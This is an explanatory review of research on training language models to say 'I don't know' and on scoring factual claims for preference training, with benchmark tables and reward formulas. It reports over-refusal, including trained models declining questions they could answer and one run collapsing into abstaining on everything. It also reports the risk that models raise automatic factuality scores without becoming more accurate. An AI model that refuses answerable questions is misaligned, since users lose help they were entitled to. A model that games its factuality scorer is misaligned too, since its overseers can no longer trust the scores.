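A student should never leave a question blank on an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the same incentive keeps language models guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance.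 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

Suppose a correct answer earns $r_c$, a wrong one $r_w$ and an abstention $r_a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right does better on average by answering if

$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_a, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for correct answers, abstentions and errors, it is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 50%. If errors also score zero, it is 0%, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. An examiner can make answering better than abstaining only above a confidence $t$ by giving abstentions zero and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints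 the 3 as 2).

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best when the penalty is high, and a model that guesses more often will do best when it is low. If the threshold is stated, a single model could adjust its behaviour and do well at every threshold.

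Their argument is about tests, which affect a model's weights only if developers use the scores to train or select models. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, on questions that people had typed into a search engine (the Natural Questions dataset). Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and on none afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its errors rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

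### Training on what the model gets wrong

Supervised methods teach abstention with examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built theirs as follows:

1. The base model answers every training question once. A question is "certain" if the answer matches the reference and "uncertain" if it doesn't.
2. The training target gives the correct answer to every question, followed by a prompt that asks whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The target then ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
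3. The model trains on these targets for one epoch. The loss covers both the answer and the statement of certainty.
4. At test time, the model answers, receives the same prompt and completes the words "I am". If it is unsure, the answer counts as declined.

R-Tuning still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, because the targets keep the correct answers, though training for a single epoch limits the harm. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that replaces the answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues later did in their relabelling experiment. The "R-Tuning" baseline in later papers is usually this simpler version.

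The R-Tuning paper tests the original version by ranking answers by the model's confidence and calculating average precision, which is high when correct answers come first. After R-Tuning on half of the subjects in MMLU, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 on the other half, compared with 67.4 after ordinary SFT. Smaller models gained less, and in two of six comparisons on unfamiliar topics R-Tuning did worse than SFT. R-Tuned models declined 87–99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no possible answer, while models with ordinary SFT declined 1–35%, even when the prompt allowed them to. But those tests contained only questions that a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

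Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes an early use of this idea in a production model. Llama 3 generated a factual question about a passage from its pre-training data, answered it several times, and judged the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta added a refusal to the training data. Because all the questions came from pre-training data, some of the refusals probably taught the model to decline questions whose answers it had stored but failed to recall.

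### Why models decline questions they could answer

Plain relabelling with "I don't know" often causes over-refusal. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), it reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's wrong answers on TriviaQA from 33.2% to 13.2%, but also its correct answers from 66.8% to 45.4%. Ordinary SFT on the same dataset lowered correct answers to 55.0%, so new refusals probably account for only part of the loss.

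One reason a model learns to decline questions it could answer is that similar questions receive opposite labels. A model may correctly name the capital of one district in Belize but not of another. The first question then keeps its answer as the target, while the second gets "I don't know". If the model represents the two questions almost identically, it can't easily learn which to decline, and training on the second example makes it more likely to decline both. Zhu and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a model's internal state can change its top answer from right to wrong, whereas its overall certainty changes more smoothly. They therefore suggest using certainty as well as correctness to choose examples.

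The other cause is that the labels become outdated. Fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling facts, but the labels still reflect what it could recall beforehand. To measure this effect, Llama 3 was briefly trained on MMLU questions that it already answered well. Among the questions where the probability of the correct answer had been below one half, that probability rose for 69%. This figure exaggerates the problem because it counts even tiny rises, and chance alone would produce many of them. On TriviaQA, where the measure was how often sampled answers were correct, the share of questions that improved was only 12–22.5%.

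Their repair leaves out unknown questions on which the model improves during this trial run. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain. On MMLU, Llama 3's errors fell from 21.6% under plain relabelling to 9.6%, but its correct answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%, and it declined 37% of the questions instead of 15%. The repair therefore made the model more accurate on the questions it answered, but did not solve over-refusal.

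An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, take the labels from the model's internal state. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that state whether the model will answer a question correctly. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the internal state as a vector, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, the distance from the boundary between "known" and "unknown" is

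$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

The probe does little better than chance near the boundary, so the method keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary. It uses "I don't know" as the target answer for those on the unknown side.

An and colleagues combine performance on known and unknown questions in one score out of 100. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, the gain was modest, from 75.0 with plain relabelling to 77.6 with their method. A simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all ten attempts, reached 76.2. Even training on the questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2, so ambiguous labels don't seem to be the main obstacle. They acknowledge that their method still causes over-refusal. When they raised the share of training questions that kept their answers, the model gave more correct answers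 but also made more errors.

Training on invented terms would avoid the labelling problem, since no model can know facts about something that doesn't exist. But abstaining on them may be too easy. In An and colleagues' test sets of unanswerable questions, models generally abstained most often on synthetic entities and less often on familiar concepts. With Qwen3 8B, their method raised abstention on synthetic entities from 78.2% to 94.5%, but left it almost unchanged on questions that contradict common sense (67.5% and 67.6%). A model trained on invented terms might learn to recognise strange names without learning which facts about real people it doesn't know.

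### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels fixed in advance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

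$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If a group consists of an abstention and an error, the abstention has a reward of 0 and an advantage of +1, while the error has a reward of −1 and an advantage of −1, so training encourages the abstention. If the group consists of an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention's advantage is −1, so training discourages it. With only two reward levels, +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, an abstention and an error have the same reward, so the model can't learn to prefer the abstention.

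The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of questions, answered without retrieved text. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two reward levels | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
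| TruthRL, three reward levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The models trained with TruthRL and relabelled SFT abstained about equally often, but the TruthRL model gave many more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. It must have been better at choosing which questions to decline. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the TruthRL model still got more questions wrong (16.0%) than right (8.2%), so it would have earned a higher reward by abstaining every time.

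Wei and colleagues found that an abstention reward of 0 worked better than −0.5 or +0.5. However, they measured success as correct answers minus errors, which also scores an abstention as 0. If each abstention scored half a point instead, the model trained with +0.5 would come out ahead in the published results, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention in the intended use.

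Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied this reward on four-option medical exam questions, keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for errors. Their prompt told models to answer only if certain. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The break-even confidence in the second column is calculated from the rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
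|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When abstentions score −0.5, the break-even confidence equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so a model never gains by abstaining. The jump for Granite also makes sense if the model can't tell which questions it will get right. Its best policy is then to answer everything when its overall accuracy is above the break-even confidence and nothing when it is below. Without training or an option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, just under the 50% needed when abstentions score zero. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, above the break-even confidence in every row.

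Even a very small reward can produce many abstentions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so a model maximizes its expected reward by answering whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. After training, Qwen3 4B declined 40% of TriviaQA questions instead of almost none, and its errors fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. The GRPO formula may explain why the effect was so large. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal has an advantage of about 2.6 whether its reward is 0.1 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. With small groups, a model can therefore learn to decline questions that it has well over a 10% chance of answering correctly.

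When Wang and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, the model also became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its errors on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, but correct answers became much more common only later.

### When the model stops answering

Gao and colleagues found that TruthRL's fixed rewards could make a model abstain on every question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions with different batch sizes, and this soon happened with batches of 64. Every answer in a group then had the same reward, so all advantages were zero and the model stopped learning.

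They trace the collapse to the mix of answers early in training. Among the groups from which the model could learn anything about abstaining, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common. There, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns more than an error. The model could also easily raise its average reward by always abstaining, since that reward was −0.17 before training, when it answered 38.7% of the questions correctly and 55.3% incorrectly. TruthRL's own runs used other data and didn't collapse, so collapse is a risk of the method and not its usual result.

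KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one answer in a group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, half of the data instead uses a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, so that groups without a correct answer don't push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for all the data. The table gives results on Natural Questions, as percentages correct, abstained and wrong.

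| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL produces more correct answers and far fewer errors than the untrained model, but more errors than fixed rewards do. If each error cancels out one correct answer, the fixed rewards were better for Qwen on this dataset, with a net score of 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1. The adaptive reward does less to discourage guessing because one lucky answer in a group makes every abstention in it count as a mistake. If eight attempts each have a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 57% of the time.

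Reinforcement learning can strengthen abstention only if the model already abstains sometimes. When Gao and colleagues used the right-or-wrong reward for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining and the second stage didn't bring abstention back. Granite almost never abstained on maths problems, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that, so Jha and colleagues had to use SFT first to teach it to abstain.

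### Knowledge of limits or general caution

A model can reduce its errors by declining questions at random, without any sense of what it knows. Zhu and colleagues use a score that gives no credit for this. If $C_0$ and $W_0$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers before training, and $C$ and $W$ are the shares afterwards, the score is

$$S = C - W \cdot \frac{C_0}{W_0}$$

Random abstention lowers $C$ and $W$ in proportion, so it scores zero. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 18.8 on TriviaQA after training on relabelled TriviaQA questions, but −0.1 on Natural Questions. Without that training, and with one sentence in the prompt telling it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, the model did worse on TriviaQA, scoring 12.0, but better on the unfamiliar Natural Questions, scoring 5.0. Ordinary SFT also reduced accuracy on Natural Questions and scored −11.7 there, so relabelling did teach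 the model something about when to abstain.

Models trained to abstain can decline many more questions they could have answered when the type of question changes. After SFT on relabelled Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined 87.8% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge, although it had answered 81.7% of them correctly before this training. In the TruthRL experiments, a model with similar training declined 91.3% of school maths problems, although it had solved 83.0% of them beforehand. Such a model has learned to abstain on unfamiliar types of question, whether or not it can find the answer.

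Reinforcement learning transferred better. The TruthRL model declined to answer only 2.7% of the same maths problems and solved 84.6%. But Gao and colleagues found that on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the fixed rewards reduced correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4% and raised abstentions from 2.1% to 28.1%. With KARL, the model answered 62.5% correctly and abstained on 11.3%.

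*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models trained by other teams on questions about the game Minecraft. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 were unanswerable because they concerned features that first appeared in pages created later. With one search per question, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version of that model fine-tuned to abstain, abstained on 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search had returned the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so failed retrieval can explain few of the refusals.

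Two other models fine-tuned to abstain showed the same pattern. All three matched or came close to the best trade-off between abstaining and answering among the other models tested. This suggests that their training made them more cautious without making them better at judging what they knew. But none of the three was trained with TruthRL or KARL, and the task combined memory with search, so the result doesn't rule out that those methods improve judgement.

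The test also distinguishes admitting ignorance from denying that something exists. When asked about copper horse armour, a recent addition to the game, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no way of knowing whether the item existed. By contrast, *HypoTermQA* (2024), a benchmark of invented terms, accepts rejecting a made-up term as a valid answer. A model that learned to call every unfamiliar term fictitious could do well on invented terms and still mislead people about anything new.

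### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Most assistants also learn to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals overlap inside the model with refusals for lack of knowledge. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in each set calls for a refusal because the model can't know the answer, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number. Another calls for a refusal on safety grounds, such as a request for a real person's private number. The other two are harmless, answerable versions of those prompts.

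For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's average internal state on the answerable prompts from its average state on the prompts it refused. The two directions were similar in all six models they tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 in the layer where they matched best (1 would mean identical directions). A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

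The order of training also mattered. When Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals and then on knowledge refusals, the models lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order preserved both abilities and still taught both kinds of refusal. The researchers didn't establish why, but the shared direction suggests that teaching one kind of refusal can affect the other. Developers who add abstention training to a finished assistant are usually following the more harmful order, because most finished assistants have already had safety training.

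## Scoring answers for truth and turning the scores into preference pairs

Most abstention training uses short questions with a reference answer, so a program can mark each reply right or wrong. A biography has no single correct version, and a professional takes about nine minutes to fact-check one, according to a figure cited by Tian and colleagues. Preference training makes the problem easier because it requires only a judgment of which of two answers is more accurate. FactTune, the method Tian and colleagues developed, makes that judgment without human labels.

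### From prompts to pairs

Tian and colleagues chose 355 well-known people and kept 59 of them for testing. They made the training data from the other 296 as follows:

1. Llama-1 7B, with a few examples in the prompt, writes ten short biographies of each person. Random sampling makes the ten differ.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into atomic claims.
3. One of two scoring methods gives every claim a truth score. The biography's score is the average over its claims.
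4. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Pairs with equal scores drop out.

For $m$ prompts with $n$ answers each and $k$ ties, the number of pairs is

$$N = m\binom{n}{2} - k$$

Ten biographies per person form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so 296 people give 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs before removing ties. A second dataset had six questions on each of 150 medical conditions and six answers per question. Its 900 questions, with 15 pairs each, give 13,500 pairs.

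The model first trains on all the sampled answers with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO. A pair with scores of 0.61 and 0.60 counts as much as one with 0.90 and 0.30, so small scoring errors can determine which answer is marked as preferred in many pairs.

### Two scores for one claim

The reference-based score is FActScore, which uses the person's Wikipedia article as the reference and a Llama-1 7B model fine-tuned for fact-checking as the judge.

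The second score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. A program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring minor ones such as "the", and the share of answers in the largest group becomes the claim's score. An ambiguous question can lower this score. If the claim is that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also draw the answer "basketball", even if the model would consistently answer "cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

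One of the paper's sample claims is that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, but the correct year is 1955. The answer counts in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Support in Wikipedia | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Does his article support "born in 1951"? | In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born? (asked 20 times) |
| **Result** | No, it gives 1955 | 1955 twelve times, 1951 five times, other years three times |
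| **Score for "born in 1951"** | 0 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| **Score for "born in 1955"** | 1 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

The self-consistency score is the same for the true and the false claim because it never compares the claim with the answers. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, point out that the score measures only how sure the model is about the question. If two biographies differ only in the birth year, the method chooses between them by chance. It can, however, favour a biography that covers subjects on which the model gives consistent answers.

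Computing the score also requires a lot of sampling. The SFT version of Llama-1 makes about 26 claims per biography, and at that rate, scoring the 2,960 training biographies would take roughly 1.5 million sampled answers.

### What FactTune achieved

Tian and colleagues trained both Llama-1 7B and Llama-2 7B on answers and confidence scores from Llama-1. So for Llama-2, "self-consistency" refers to the consistency of the older Llama-1. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

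| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% |
| Llama-1, Wikipedia scores | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2% |
| Llama-1, self-consistency scores | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| Llama-2, self-consistency scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |
| Llama-2 Chat, from Meta | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% |

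Training with Wikipedia scores was a strict improvement over SFT for both models. Training with self-consistency scores removed about as many errors but also some correct claims, as one would expect from a score that mainly rewards staying on safe subjects. But when Tian and colleagues started from Llama-2 Chat, training with self-consistency scores raised correct claims from 19.03 to 20.91 and cut errors from 6.41 to 4.84.

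In the paper, the model trained on Wikipedia scores had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2 Chat, but it also made fewer correct claims, so the result isn't a strict improvement. Training Llama-2 Chat itself on Wikipedia scores both increased its correct claims, to 19.94, and reduced its incorrect claims, to 4.06.

The medical gains were smaller. Llama-2's precision rose from 63.5% to 78.3% with Wikipedia scores and to 70.4% with self-consistency. Llama-1 gained only about one point from self-consistency, and its answers contained more errors than before.

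A model trained on an automatic score may learn to raise the score without becoming more accurate, so Tian and colleagues had crowdworkers count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers. By the workers' counts, the precision of its biographies was 58.2% after SFT and 84.6% after training with Wikipedia-based scores. FActScore, the automatic measure, overestimated precision both times, at 66.9% and 92.1%, but showed almost the same gain. This is good evidence that the model didn't merely exploit the automatic judge. The comparison is a poor test of whether gaps in Wikipedia affected the scores, because the workers checked claims against the same articles.

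The training also changed the style. GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained model as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 prompts and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 prompts. Sentences became simpler, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. A sample about the businessman Mukesh Ambani shows that precision can rise when a model corrects errors or leaves out details. The SFT model wrote that he was born in Mumbai, while both trained models correctly gave Aden. They also left out the SFT model's figures for his company's shops and factories, details a 7B model easily gets wrong.

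### Which parts of the scoring mattered

Tian and colleagues also varied the self-consistency score, using 12 sampled answers per question instead of 20.

| What the model answers again | How answers are grouped | Precision on biographies | Precision on medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and similar phrases in the text | Same words | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| A question about each claim | Same words | 84.0% | 67.3% |
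| A question about each claim | GPT-3.5 judges the meaning | 79.4% | 66.8% |

Turning whole claims into questions was much better for biographies than resampling the names in them, and made no difference for medical answers. Grouping the answers with GPT-3.5 instead of word matching made the biographies worse, although GPT-3.5 can recognise that two phrasings mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. An error that affects all answers equally doesn't change their ranking, and the preference pairs depend only on the ranking.

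The experiments covered 7B models and two kinds of request, and every person and condition had a Wikipedia page.

### When the reference lacks the fact

A reference-based score can only confirm what the reference contains. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because the fact appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

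To measure how often the score is wrong, three annotators with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict on 70.0% of the claims, and SAFE, which uses Google Search, matched it on 84.5%. Zhao and colleagues' checker matched it on 89.3%. It searches Wikipedia first, then runs one Google search for each claim Wikipedia didn't support. It cost about 7 cents per answer, compared with 2 cents for FActScore and 49 for SAFE.

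A true detail that is missing from the Wikipedia article lowers a biography's score just as a false one does, so the preference pairs probably train the model to match Wikipedia's content as well as to be truthful.

Averaging over claims also favours short answers, whichever score is used. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the claims were true, compared with 90.5% for 500-word biographies. Early mistakes were not the main cause, since putting a false detail into the first sentence lowered the precision of the second by only half a point, and later sentences were no worse. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it starts with the facts it is most likely to get right and then runs out of them. Amatya and colleagues found a related flaw in some later methods, whose rewards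 credited length, format or brevity instead of factuality.

### When the model repeats its mistakes

Self-consistency fails when the model is consistently wrong. If the model gives the same false birthplace in all 20 answers, the claim gets the maximum score of 1. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error and counts one whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong and all 15 sampled answers agree with it. In Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B and Llama models from 1B to 70B, other errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors are therefore a larger share of the errors in larger models.

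Tan and colleagues tested how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure of how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning reached 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. That drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the sampled answers agree. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on these errors, with AUROC falling from 0.76 to 0.63, and this drop is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

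A second model can help detect errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe of the second model's internal state improved detection, most of all when that model was larger and from another family. Tan and colleagues used this method to detect errors, not to build training pairs.

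Step-by-step reasoning may make agreement between a model's answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. Reasoning reduced the number of errors but made the remaining ones more alike in all ten comparisons. On a set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8B model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. The tests covered maths and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on biographies is unknown.

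Wrong labels don't always ruin training, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) studied reinforcement learning that treats a model's most common answer as correct. The updates pointed in almost the same direction as updates from true labels, because the mistakes on different prompts had no common pattern and cancelled out. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels changed the direction little, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed the match. Training on true labels still gave better final results.

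If the same holds for preference pairs, scattered errors about individual facts matter less than biases that affect every prompt, such as a preference for short answers or for facts found in Wikipedia.

### Scoring the claim itself

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2024) has the model judge its own claims. The model receives the question and the claimed answer, then chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it assigns to "True" is the claim's score. Unlike FactTune's self-consistency score, this score can distinguish 1951 from 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year.

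The model was overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it as a judge. It wrote 30 answers to each of 82,362 questions, mostly based on Wikipedia. A separate program compared these with reference answers, and the model learned to label the right ones true and the wrong ones false. They kept repeated answers in the data so that the judge's confidence would reflect how often the model was right. Training the judge therefore requires reference answers, although using it to make the biography pairs does not.

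They then sampled 30 biographies per person and paired each of the best-scoring ones, as the preferred answer, with each of the rest. For Llama-2, the best-scoring ones were the top half, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 pairs per person before accounting for ties. The table shows correct claims, false claims and precision for biographies of 100 other people.

| Source of the scores | LLaMA 7B | Llama-2 7B |
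|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.7 / 16.9 / 30.7% | 8.8 / 12.7 / 40.5% |
| FactTune's self-consistency, rebuilt | 11.0 / 21.3 / 30.9% | 12.6 / 16.2 / 42.7% |
| The model's own judgement | 6.2 / 13.2 / 31.3% | 8.5 / 11.2 / 42.7% |
| Its judgement after training as a judge | 8.5 / 13.5 / 38.3% | 12.1 / 14.4 / 46.5% |

The trained judge gave the highest precision for both models. It was a strict improvement for LLaMA, but Llama-2 also made more false claims. Without the extra training, the judge helped little. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the untrained judge had an AUROC of 0.51, about as good as guessing, and training raised it only to 0.59. Self-judgement and self-consistency share a weakness, because a model that has learned a misconception will also score it as true.

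The rebuilt FactTune gained far less than the original. It added 3.3 correct and 4.4 false claims per biography for LLaMA, and 3.8 correct and 3.5 false claims for Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to using fewer training prompts, which covered 50 people instead of 296. Those 50 people still yield as many as 11,250 preference pairs for Llama-2, so the variety of prompts may matter more than the number of pairs.

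Chen and colleagues also score the claim itself but use repetition instead of judgement. They sample 30 answers to a prompt, treat each sentence as a claim and group sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses one point for every other sentence. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair. Grouping requires only a small language model and no calls to GPT-3.5.

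On biographies, the precision of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 55.9% to 58.0%, and that of Phi-3 Mini rose from 41.7% to 51.8%. Llama's answers grew from 61 to 68 claims, while Phi-3's shrank from 88 to 67. Multiplying precision by length suggests that Llama made about five more correct claims and two more false ones per answer, while Phi-3 made about two fewer correct claims and 19 fewer false ones. Chen and colleagues think the difference arises because Phi-3 repeats itself less across samples, so more of its sentences lose points and its shorter answers score higher.

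### Combining imperfect scores

If two scores make different mistakes, the pairs on which they agree should have more reliable labels. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested this on summaries, which were judged on whether they agree with their source text, not on whether they are true of the world.

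The method used two scores that take little compute. One measures how similar the summary is to the source in meaning, and the other checks whether the source implies the summary. Their scales aren't comparable, so the method used each score only to pick the better summary in a pair, and dropped the pair if the picks differed. This removed 27–37% of pairs. The summaries in a pair had nearly the same wording, so that they would differ in facts more than in style.

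On a separate measure of consistency, Llama 3.2 3B got 86.1 out of 100 on news articles before training. After training on pairs of near-identical summaries, it got 85.0 and 86.5 with each score alone, 87.5 with both, and 88.7 when pairs on which the two scores disagreed were removed. But removing those pairs lowered the result for GPT-J, an older model, from 95.6 to 93.7 on Reddit posts.

Agreement between the two scores can't remove a bias they share. A ChatGPT judge of overall quality preferred the new summaries to those of the starting models in only 39–51% of comparisons, and the reasons it gave suggest that the new summaries avoided inconsistencies by leaving out detail. Ye and colleagues accept this as a trade-off.

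### Better signals from the model's probabilities

A claim's raw probability is a poor measure of its truth because it also depends on wording and on how common the words are. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to cancel those influences by measuring the probability of the same claim twice, once after a prompt that announces a factual statement and once after a prompt that announces a non-factual one. If $q_1(y)$ and $q_0(y)$ are the two probabilities of the claim $y$, the evidence for it and the resulting estimate that it is true are

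$$E(y) = \log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y), \qquad P(\text{true} \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E(y) + \alpha)}}$$

$\alpha$ reflects how common true claims are and is zero if half of all claims are true. In practice, the method divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. If the results are −2.0 and −2.4, $E$ is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.60.

Across 24 models and eight languages, this score separated true from false statements about as well as asking the model to choose between "True" and "False" (an AUROC of 0.689 compared with 0.694). Its probabilities were better calibrated, with a mean error of 0.115 compared with 0.206. For preference pairs, separation matters more than calibration because only the order of the scores counts. The score separated statements better than the True/False question in English (0.78 compared with 0.74) but was weak in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.6 or less.

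Srey and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 4B to give Hindi claims the same evidence score as their English translations. They trained on the score directly, without preference pairs. Precision on Hindi biographies of 50 people rose from 27.5% to 32.9%. Correct claims per biography rose from 3.22 to 3.59 while total claims fell from 11.72 to 10.92, which is a strict improvement, but a small one measured on few people.

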